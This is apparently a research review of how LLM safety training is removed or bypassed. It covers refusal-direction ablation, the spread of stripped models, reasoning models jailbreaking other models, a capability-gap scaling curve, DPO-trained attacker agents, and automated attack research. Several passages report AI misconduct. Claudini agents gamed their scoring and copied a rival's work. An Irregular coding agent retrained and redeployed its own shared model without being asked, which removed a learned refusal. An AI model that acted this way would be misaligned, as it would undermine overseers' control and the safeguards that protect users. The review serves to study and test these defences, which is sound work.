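| Model | Unedited | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
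|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited Llama-2 models still refused most requests when the system prompt was included. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further analysis suggested that the wording alone doesn't explain the difference between the models. Some of Llama-2's safety behaviour evidently did not depend on the deleted direction. This remaining behaviour gives little protection in practice, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt. Without the prompt, between a fifth and two fifths of the attacks still failed, so the basic edit is less thorough than the best fine-tuning attacks.

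The same direction may explain how some jailbreaks work. Adding certain strings of apparent nonsense to a harmful request makes a model comply. In a test limited to one such string and one small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that the string suppressed the refusal direction almost to its level on harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length did not.

### Whether one direction is enough

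Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that more than one direction can control refusal. They searched for directions with gradient descent, the method used to train models, instead of averaging activations. In the same model, they found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as cones of directions in which any single direction controls refusal.

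Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned crime or hate speech, and others concerned requests that were too vague or that the model could not carry out. Most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions made a model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as a moral judgement or a terse expression of confusion.

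Deleting a direction had less uniform effects. Joad and colleagues assembled varied prompts that each model had refused and measured what share of those refusals disappeared. With a direction taken from one kind of refusal, the best result was 14% for Gemma-2-9B, 39% for Llama-3-8B and 74% for Qwen-7B, and most results were far lower. With a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds, the figures were 81%, 70% and 87%. An attacker can therefore get around much of the complexity by averaging over more varied prompts. Joad and colleagues studied only these three fairly small models and made no claim about much larger ones, where refusal could have more backups.

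According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal in different directions, and that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This fits the earlier finding that a simple classifier can detect harm from a model's activations while the model is writing a harmful answer. If the same holds after abliteration, the edited model still represents the request as harmful, and the edit has removed only the link between that representation and refusal.

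### What the edit costs in ability

Arditi and colleagues compared the original and edited versions of the largest model in each of five families. On MMLU, the changes in score ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.1. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 1.5. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that have a popular but false answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Those losses ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 points.

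The same pattern appears in a more recent model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. One abliterated version had about 216,000 downloads when an independent test compared it with the original in 2026.

| Test | Original | Abliterated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.4% | 83.8% | −0.7 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.3% | 34.5% | −5.8 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.3% | 51.4% | −6.9 |

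The change in MMLU is small enough to be partly noise, but the drop on TruthfulQA is clearly larger. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. The edit might also make a model more willing to go along with popular beliefs. No one has yet separated these explanations.

Part of the loss comes from how people choose the direction. When Wollschläger and colleagues optimised the direction to leave harmless answers unchanged, the loss on TruthfulQA shrank by 40% on average across seven models. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 before any edit, 52.8 with the averaged direction removed and 56.7 with the optimised one removed. The publisher of the Qwen3.5-27B version calls its method a crude proof of concept, so a more careful edit of that model might cause a smaller loss. The current loss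 matters more to ordinary users who wanted fewer refusals than to someone who wants working malicious code.

### Edited models as agents

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether an edited model can still carry out a task in several steps. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, an early study from October 2024 by Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B tools such as email, a web browser and a simulated cryptocurrency wallet. It then set the model 28 harmful tasks, including bribing an official and stealing a password. The unedited model refused all 28 when asked for the same things in an ordinary chat, but as an agent it completed 18 and refused only 7. After the edit, it failed or refused only 2. Its performance on harmless tasks fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

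The edit therefore carried over to agents, but the safety training had been weak there even before the edit. The tasks were also simple, and for some of them the only evidence of success was the model's own report.

David and Gervais (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They gave four pairs of models 30 tasks on finding and documenting security flaws in a sealed environment. Each pair consisted of an official model and a stripped version published by someone else.

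| Model | Official version, tasks completed | Stripped version, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |

In the fourth pair, the abliterated Llama 3.1 8B could not use the tools in the required format. Something other than refusal must explain at least part of the stripped Gemma models' large advantage, because the official 31B model never visibly refused a task and the stripped versions also did better on ordinary coding. Stripped models published online may also differ from the originals in other ways, such as extra fine-tuning and compression.

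The Llama result probably comes from a fault in that particular copy. Lermen and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B themselves in 2024, and their version completed 26 of the 28 harmful tasks. Abliteration can leave an agent's skills intact, but someone who downloads an abliterated model can't assume that it did.

### Programs that find the edit

The original method required some judgement about which direction to use and where to apply it. Free programs now make those choices. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested four of them on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One program, Heretic, was the only one that worked on all 16. It tries different settings automatically and looks for a version with few refusals and little change in its answers to harmless prompts. To measure that change, it compares the probabilities that the original and edited models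 give to the first token of a reply:

D = Σ P(i) log [ P(i) / Q(i) ]

P(i) is the original model's probability for token i, Q(i) is the edited model's, and D is zero if the two agree completely.

Young reports full results for eight models. A search with 50 trials took 33 to 109 minutes per model and left 2 to 54 refusals per 100 harmful requests. Zephyr-7B refused least, but its developers had not trained it with safety in mind, so its result shows little about the program. StableLM-2-12B refused most. Young counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, and a check with a separate classifier showed that this method often mistook answers with disclaimers for refusals, so the edits probably worked better than the counts suggest.

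The cost in mathematical ability was harder to predict. These are the three models for which Young measured GSM8K before and after the Heretic edit:

| Model | Change in first-token predictions (D) | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 48.5% | 48.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 70.9% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 44.6% | 40.1% |

Mistral's predictions changed the most, but its math score did not fall. Yi lost almost 19 points even though its predictions changed less. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Yi's result shows that a search can do well on the measure it optimizes and still badly damage the model. A simpler program that makes a single pass in about two minutes left Yi's score at 72.4%, no worse than the original. Young did not compare how many refusals remained after each program, so the milder edit may have left more of them.

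### The market in stripped models

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to edit one, because others have already published such models. In October 2024, Lermen and colleagues counted 771 models with "abliterated" in the name on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. In July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

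Broader searches have found more models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, and found that new uploads had grown from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories, of which 3,471 held original stripped models and 8,164 held compressed copies. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend such models. These counts aren't directly comparable, because their definitions differ and some include models stripped by fine-tuning. But they show that copying is now more common than new editing. One person's edit can supply thousands of users, who are unaffected by how hard it was to make.

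In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters and strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. According to Baptista and Chen, the company also said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights that people download.

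By the end of that month, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration had launched its own version with the refusals removed. The company says it deletes the refusal mechanism and that reasoning, coding and agent skills "carry over unchanged" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Other edited models have ranged in tests from no measurable loss of capability to a serious loss, so buyers would need to see test results for this model. The company says its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

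People may not have needed the edit to misuse GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The research was done at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. With its safety restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, according to Stokel-Walker. It also wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The edit makes misuse more reliable and convenient, since the user no longer has to find a jailbreak that works.

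Hugging Face bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, and in October 2026 it removed a GLM-5.3 version that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Other versions from the same maker, also stripped of refusal, stayed up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Many users, including security testers whose legitimate requests resemble attacks, have harmless reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse.

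### What a more capable modifying model could add

Like fine-tuning, abliteration requires very little skill from the modifying model. An AI agent with the weights and suitable hardware could run an existing program for an hour or two, or download an abliterated copy of the target if one is already online.

A more capable modifying model could do better where these programs fall short. Some models still refused often after Heretic's search, and a capable modifying model could read those refusals and choose more varied prompts for the average. It could test mathematics and tool use directly instead of relying on first-token predictions, and so reject an edit like the one that damaged Yi. It could also adapt the software to a new kind of model. Three of Young's four programs worked on only 5 to 11 of the 16 models, though some combinations went untested. Some developers now train models to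 resist the edit, which might make skill matter more. None of these studies compared strong and weak modifying models, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

No matter how capable the modifying model is, it can't make the target more knowledgeable through abliteration alone. Unlike fine-tuning, abliteration uses no example answers, so at worst the target keeps its existing abilities and stops refusing.

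## Models that jailbreak other models, and how much the capability gap matters

Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, where a modifying model can often do no more than send prompts and read the replies. It must then use a jailbreak to get past the safety training. Researchers who study jailbreaks call the modifying model the attacker. The attacker's ability should matter more for jailbreaking than for fine-tuning or abliteration, because existing programs largely automate those two methods, whereas the target of a jailbreak may recognise what the attacker is trying to do.

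### Four attackers and nine targets

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the targets could not see this planning. Each attacker received instructions naming a harmful request, then tried to get the target to answer it over a ten-turn conversation. The study used nine target models and 70 requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and explosives. Every conversation opened with "Hi!", and nobody intervened after that. Three language models graded each of the target's replies from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

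The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. It tried each request with all 36 pairings of four attackers and nine targets, for ten turns each, which produced 360 replies per request. A request counted as a success if any one of those replies got the top score, and 68 of the 70 requests did. The figure therefore applies to someone who can try every pairing and needs to succeed only once. The share of individual replies that got the top score was much lower, at 7.89% for cybercrime, the highest of any category, and 2.31% for drugs. Those percentages understate how effective the attacks were, because the attackers deliberately began most conversations harmlessly.

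The share of the 70 requests on which at least one attacker got a top-scoring reply varied greatly between targets. The table gives this share for the seven targets with figures published in the main text.

| Target | Requests with a top-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
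| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |

Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant target, and DeepSeek-V3 was the least resistant. General ability doesn't explain this order, since Llama 3.1 70B is older and weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash but complied with fewer than half as many requests.

The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 235B kept revealing its planned tactics to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped after a success, in some cases because it recognised the jailbreak and refused to continue, while Grok 3 Mini went on asking for more detail. All four were ordinary released models, and whatever safety training they had did not reliably stop them from attacking another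 model.

"Without human help" also needs qualification. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the attackers instructions, refined through extensive testing, that suggested persuasive tactics and explained how to respond to a refusal. When they gave an attacker only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it did not appear able to. The attackers mostly used the tactics they had been given, adapting them to each conversation. They flattered the target or built rapport in about 85% of their messages, and claimed an educational or research purpose in about 69%.

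Two control experiments help show what the attackers added. In the first, the researchers put the 70 requests directly to the targets. The average score was below 0.5, so the attackers' conversations clearly made a difference. In the second, they gave the attackers' instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and tested it on ten of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential, but their results only partly support this. DeepSeek-V3's targets averaged 0.89 per reply, which is lower than DeepSeek-R1's 1.85 but higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, which is a reasoning model. Reasoning seems to help an attacker that can also hide its plans.

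### What "alignment regression" means

Hagendorff and colleagues describe how more capable models could make safety harder to maintain, although developers usually hope for the opposite. In what they call alignment regression, each new generation of models is better at reasoning and planning, and people can use those abilities to undermine the safety training of earlier, less capable models. The loss of safety occurs in the older models, and the new model that attacks them might itself behave well towards its users.

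The experiment shows that released models can break the safety training of others, including some of the same generation. It does not show whether stronger models are better attackers, because it tested only four attackers and did not measure their general ability, and the one whose name suggests the largest model did worst. Testing whether attacks improve with ability would require systematically varying the ability of both attackers and targets.

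### Measuring the gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trying to jailbreak the other. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The attackers were 22 open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families. The 29 targets also included closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

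Safety-trained models often refuse to take part in an attack, which would have made unwilling attackers look unskilled. The researchers therefore removed the attackers' refusals by LoRA fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. The attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, the exam that TamperBench also used, changed by at most four percentage points.

Each attacker then used four published attack procedures against each target. Typically, the attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a rating of it, and revises the prompt. Each attacker had about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. A separate judge model decided whether each attempt worked, and each attacker-target pair's score comes from its most successful procedure.

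Three trends came out of this:

- An attacker's success, averaged over all targets, rises almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation is above 0.84.
- A target's vulnerability falls slowly as its score approaches that of the strongest attacker, and quickly once it is ahead.
- Attackers' success correlates more closely with their scores on subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with their scores in the sciences and engineering.

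To turn the first two trends into a prediction, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line for each target and took the median:

log [ s / (1 − s) ] = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

gap = log [ a / (1 − a) ] − log [ t / (1 − t) ]

Here s is the predicted attack success rate, a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score after its refusals are removed, and t is the unmodified target's score, all as fractions between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural. Each bracket contains odds, so a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly has odds of 3 to 1. The gap is zero when the two models score the same, positive when the attacker is ahead and negative when the target is. The coefficient 1.73 determines how steeply the predicted success rate changes with the gap, and −0.79 determines the rate when the gap is zero.

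Suppose Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 0.62, attacks Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 0.45. Then log(0.62/0.38) is 0.49 and log(0.45/0.55) is −0.20, so the gap is 0.69. The right-hand side of the equation is 1.73 × 0.69 − 0.79, or 0.40. Converting that back gives s = 1/(1 + e^−0.40), or about 0.60, so the curve predicts that the attacker will succeed on 60% of the requests within its 25 attempts. The table also shows this calculation for two equally capable models and for the reverse attack.

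| Attacker | Target | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (0.62) | Qwen2.5-7B (0.45) | 0.69 | 60% |
| Any model | A model with the same score | 0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (0.46) | Qwen2.5-72B (0.63) | −0.69 | 12% |

Removing refusals slightly changed the two models' scores, so the scores differ between rows. Doubling the attacker's odds relative to the target's multiplies the odds of a successful jailbreak by about 3.3. An attacker needs a gap of about 0.46 to succeed half the time.

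On this curve, the predicted success rate depends only on the capability gap between the two models, so it stays the same if attackers and targets improve at the same rate. The risk grows for models that stay in service while attackers improve. Against a target that scores 0.63, the predicted success rate is 30% for an attacker that scores 0.62 and 67% for a later attacker that scores 0.80. This is a narrower version of alignment regression, and a better supported one. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the release of a much stronger open-weight model is a reason to test existing systems again.

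The researchers use the same calculation to forecast how well people could jailbreak future models. They treat a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898. Based on the curve, that person would succeed about 11% of the time against a future model that scored 0.95. This forecast is the least secure part of the study because it assumes that skill at jailbreaking follows from a score on an academic exam, and that people don't get better at it. The researchers themselves point out that people apply what they learn from one exploit to the next.

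### How far to trust the curve

The best evidence for the curve is that the version fitted to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results on closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which were not used to fit it. Those models were all more capable than every attacker, though, so the test covers only attacks by weaker models on stronger ones. The basic pattern also held with ClearHarm, a different set of requests about catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons, although every attacker did better on that set than on HarmBench.

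Three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B resisted much stronger attackers far better than expected from their scores, but later Llama models returned to the common trend. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too much, and that Llama-3-8B was trained against attacks. If so, developers can train models to resist prompt attacks in ways that have little to do with capability, and the wide spread among Hagendorff's targets suggests the same. The resistance didn't carry over to attacks on the weights. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered nearly everything after harmful fine-tuning.

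For the other targets, the study can't fully separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. A more capable model may be better at working out what a user really wants, but more capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. Giving every target the same safety training would have separated the two effects, but Panfilov and colleagues judged it far too expensive and unlike how developers make real models safe. Developers also rarely publish how much safety training they do.

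MMLU-Pro is a poor measure of the capability gap once models score near the top of it. When an attacker scores 0.50 and a target 0.52, the predicted success rate is 28%, close to the 31% for models with equal scores. When they score 0.90 and 0.92, the same two-point difference lowers the prediction to 23%. A handful of faulty exam questions could have that much effect. Anyone applying the curve to today's strongest models would need to refit it using a harder test.

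The link with social science is suggestive at most. Capable models score higher on almost everything, so all of the correlations were high, and the study did not vary persuasive skill separately from general capability. The researchers speculate that good attackers draw on an understanding of people, as human con artists do. Hagendorff's attackers mostly used flattery and false pretexts, which fits that idea, but their instructions had suggested most of their tactics. If the researchers are right, developers who test new models only for dangerous scientific knowledge are missing an ability that matters for attacking other models. Panfilov and colleagues argue that developers should also measure persuasion before release.

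They also tested whether it helps to have a capable model rate the attempts. With two fixed attackers, a more capable judge was better at picking out the most promising prompt, but didn't affect whether any of the 25 prompts worked. A better judge therefore helps an attacker who can make only one attempt, for instance because the provider closes suspicious accounts, but not one who can send all 25.

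### Small models trained to attack

The curve describes general-purpose models that follow a set of instructions for attacking. Training a model specifically to attack gives very different results.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to take a description of a desired reply and write a prompt that gets a target model to produce it. They first collected ordinary prompts and the target's replies, then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. After this stage, an 8-billion-parameter investigator could get its target, Llama-3.1 8B, to comply with 42% of 50 harmful requests, given 25 candidate prompts for each. The next stage used DPO, a preference-training method that developers also use for safety training. The investigator wrote several prompts for the same harmful reply,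 and the researchers trained it to prefer the ones that made the target more likely to give that reply. This raised the success rate to close to 100%.

Li and colleagues then repeated the training with an investigator of only 1 billion parameters. It succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests against the same 8-billion-parameter target. The investigator succeeded every time in a second test, where it had to get the target to repeat a given harmful sentence word for word.

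Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.19 on MMLU-Pro with its refusals removed, and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.41. The capability gap is −1.09, for which the curve predicts a success rate of about 6%. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Li and colleagues say their judge sometimes counts a failure as a success. But these differences are unlikely to explain the difference between 6% and 84%.

Results on larger targets were more mixed. Li and colleagues tested other models with the prompts that the 8-billion-parameter investigator had learned to write for Llama-3.1 8B.

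| Target | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, the model it trained against | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 28% at best |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% |

The result for Llama-3.3 70B is again far above the curve, which predicts about 10%. Outside the Llama family, most of the advantage disappeared. Some of the remaining advantage probably came from people, because the first stage used real conversations between users and chatbots, which may have included jailbreaks that users had invented. When Li and colleagues used artificial conversations instead, success fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but stayed at 88% on the larger Llama.

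Training against a particular target explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The curve uses an exam score as a proxy for attacking skill, which is reasonable when every attacker has had the same preparation. But an investigator has had thousands of chances to learn what works on one model, and an exam in psychology or law wouldn't measure that. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture a weak model that has been trained into a strong attacker, and add that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones. The drop from 98% on a larger Llama to 28% or less on other companies' models is what one would expect if an investigator mostly learns what works on its target and closely related models.

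The training also needed the exact probability that the target assigned to the harmful reply, which the researchers used to decide which prompts were better. This probability is easy to get from a model's weights but usually impossible to get from a hosted service. A modifying model could practise on an open-weight model and then attack a hosted one from the same family, as the Llama result shows. Against a closed model with no open relative, it would have to learn from the replies alone or rely on general ability, and the capability gap probably matters most in that case.

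Being much more capable than the attacker therefore doesn't guarantee that the target is safe. A capable modifying model could also train a small specialist to do the attacking, since collecting data and running DPO are routine engineering work. Neither study tested this option.

### An agent that improves the attacks

A capable model can work on the methods that produce jailbreaks instead of writing the jailbreaks itself. *Claudini* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did this research by themselves.

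These attacks use a target model's weights to calculate which short piece of added text would push it towards a chosen output. *Claudini* gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 the code and past results of more than 30 published attack methods, along with a program that scored any new method within a fixed amount of compute. The agent read the results, wrote a new method, ran it and checked the score, then repeated this about a hundred times. People could step in if the agent got stuck or began to cheat.

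The main test targeted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that filters messages by deciding whether they break a safety policy. A successful attack makes it pass a dangerous message as safe. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of the time (19 requests). The agent's best method reached 80% (32 requests), and a second, independent run reached 75%. The 80% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result among many versions tried on the same 40 requests, but the 47.5% is also the best of 33.

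The agents' methods also worked on a model that none of the agents had seen. The agents developed the methods on three small models, with random text as the desired output. The researchers then used them against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The best new method succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after careful tuning. The attacker still needed the new target's weights to run the method.

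*Claudini* compared an AI agent with ordinary tuning, which helps show what capability can add. An ordinary optimiser, similar to the one that was enough in TamperBench, got 100 trials on each of 25 existing methods. The agent beat the optimiser's best result on its sixth attempt, and eventually reduced the error on the task to about a tenth of the optimiser's. The optimiser could only adjust a method's settings, whereas the agent could combine parts of different methods.

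The agent made most of its progress by recombining and adjusting published ideas. Its few new ideas were mainly ways for a search to escape when it got stuck. Without the collection of earlier methods, the agent did far worse, even though it could still search the internet. It did about as well running on Kimi K2.6 as on Claude Opus 4.6, but clearly worse on GPT-5.5.

### Testing defences with attacking agents

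*Claudini* argues that attacks by AI agents should become "the minimum bar for defense evaluation". Security researchers have repeatedly found that defences tend to look strong against the attacks that existed when they were built, then fail against attacks designed for them. A fair test therefore requires someone to study the defence and attack it specifically, but this takes skilled people a lot of time, so many defences are never tested this way. An agent can do at least part of the work automatically. *Claudini* concludes that if a defence can't survive an agent's attack, claims that it is robust are not credible.

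The defences of the hardened models in TamperBench looked much better in small tests than under a systematic search. The same caution applies to a defence that Hagendorff and colleagues tried. They added a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if the conversation had asked for or built up to anything harmful. Against DeepSeek-R1, only 5 of 900 messages then led to a top-scoring reply. That is a large improvement for very little effort, although nobody measured how many harmless requests the target began to refuse. But the attacker had only ten turns in each conversation to find a way round the new instruction, and could not carry anything it learned into the next one. An agent that could study a hundred failed conversations and rewrite its approach would be a much harder test.

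One objection is that passing such a test shows rather little, because an agent that mostly recombines known ideas can miss a weakness that a person with a new idea would find. *Claudini* acknowledges this and treats the agents' results as a lower bound on what such research can do. The risk is that developers will present passing this minimum test as sufficient.

Two developers could also both report that their defence had survived an attacking agent after tests of very different strength, because results depended heavily on which model ran the agent and on the methods it started with. A useful standard would have to specify the agent, its starting material and its budget, and strengthen all three as models improve.

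Agents also cheat. Late in one of the *Claudini* runs, after about 95 versions, the agent had run out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring by lengthening the added text beyond the limit and searching for lucky random starting points. These tricks improved its score on the training request but not on the held-out ones. Another agent looked at the solutions of a rival running on the same computers and tried to build on them. Neither behaviour would have fooled researchers who kept separate test data and read the logs, but a developer who trusted the agent's own score could badly overestimate or underestimate a defence.

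A fourth difficulty is that the test may assume more access than real attackers have. *Claudini*'s methods need the target's weights. Attackers can get these for an open-weight filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but a company that keeps its filter private could fairly say that a customer can't attack it this way. A realistic test of a private filter would use an agent that can only send prompts.

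Publishing better attacks helps attackers too. *Claudini* released its methods and code on the grounds that the weaknesses exist anyway and the methods are not a dramatic advance. The methods require access to a model's weights, which reduces the harm to closed models. This doesn't protect open-weight models, though their refusals were already easy to remove.

### Coding agents as targets

Most of the targets so far are models from 2025 or earlier, so attack success rates against them are weak evidence of what current models would do. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Agent Hacks Agents*. They attacked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running in turn on three open-weight models from 2026 (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful, such as exposing protected data. The attacker could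 send messages or plant text in material the agent would read, but could not access the weights.

Their system is also a research loop, run by Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Before each attack, it writes down why the attack should work and what result would disprove that explanation. It keeps the explanations that hold up in repeated tests and uses them to write attacks for tasks it has not seen, with one attempt at each. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival method. Success rates ranged from roughly 75% on one set of tasks to between 20% and 25% on another.

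The advantage is less clear than those two averages suggest. The attacks that come with the three sets of tasks, which anyone can download, succeeded about 37% of the time over the same settings, more than any of the rival methods. On one set, they did slightly better than the new system. The rival methods also used a different model, Qwen-3.7-Max, to develop their attacks. If stronger models make better attackers, some of the 14-point lead may come from using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rather than from the new system's method. Mao and colleagues did not measure the capability gap between attackers and targets, so their results can't confirm or refute the curve for 2026 models.

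They do show that an attacking agent can be useful to the defender. Developers can use each explanation to decide what to repair, because it includes the condition that makes an attack possible, such as an agent that doesn't check who is asking for a privileged change. Repairs based on these conditions cut attack success by 41 percentage points on one set of tasks, about 14 points more than the best general-purpose defence. By *Claudini*'s standard, the next step would be to run the research agent against the repaired version and count the attacks it finds.

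## A coding agent that retrained the model it ran on

In nearly all the experiments described so far, someone had set out to get past a model's safeguards. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the security company Irregular, describes a case in which nobody had. A coding agent was given a routine maintenance task and, without being told to, retrained the model it ran on and put the new version into service. Later copies of the agent would therefore run on the retrained model.

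### One model in two jobs

An organisation that hosts its own open-weight model may use it for several jobs at once. Irregular built a small system of this kind, in which two instances of a model loaded the same weights. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented.

If a user asked for a new column in the table "rows" containing the rating minus 1.09, for example, the application should have produced this:

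`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

At first the model got 0% of the held-out test requests right. It could not have learned an invented language in pretraining, and starting from 0% made any later improvement easy to measure.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some local tests, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned that model, and deployed the new version for both the application and future coding agents.

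Fine-tuning is a sensible way to teach a model a language it has never seen, and a human engineer might have made the same choice. The agent could have done all this without wanting a different successor. The problem is that an instruction to fix a failing system leaves open which parts the agent may change, and this agent was able to change a component that other services shared.

### When agents chose to retrain

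Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application itself. The choice also depended strongly on the agent's ability. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the project's files suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. Irregular's summary gives the direction of these effects but no rates.

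The experiment shows that an agent can retrain the model it runs on, but not how often agents do so in ordinary workplaces. Irregular had built an environment that favoured retraining. The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the route to deployment, and the task required knowledge that the model lacked. An agent without any one of those three kinds of access could not have completed the same steps.

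The modifying model and its target were also the same model, so there was no capability gap. A stronger modifying model might complete the update more often, or might be better at noticing that it should ask first, but Irregular's setup did not test this. If capable models are the ones that try retraining unprompted, organisations should expect more of it as the models behind their agents improve.

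### A lost refusal and a leaked secret

Irregular also demonstrated that an agent's retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. This can happen in at least two ways. The agent may treat the refusal as part of the fault it has to fix, or the refusal may fade as a side effect of training on unrelated examples, as happened when researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless text. An agent collecting examples of a query language has little reason to include refusals. The loss of one learned refusal is much narrower evidence than TamperBench's scores on a full set of harmful requests, and it doesn't show how much of a model's safety training such retraining would remove.

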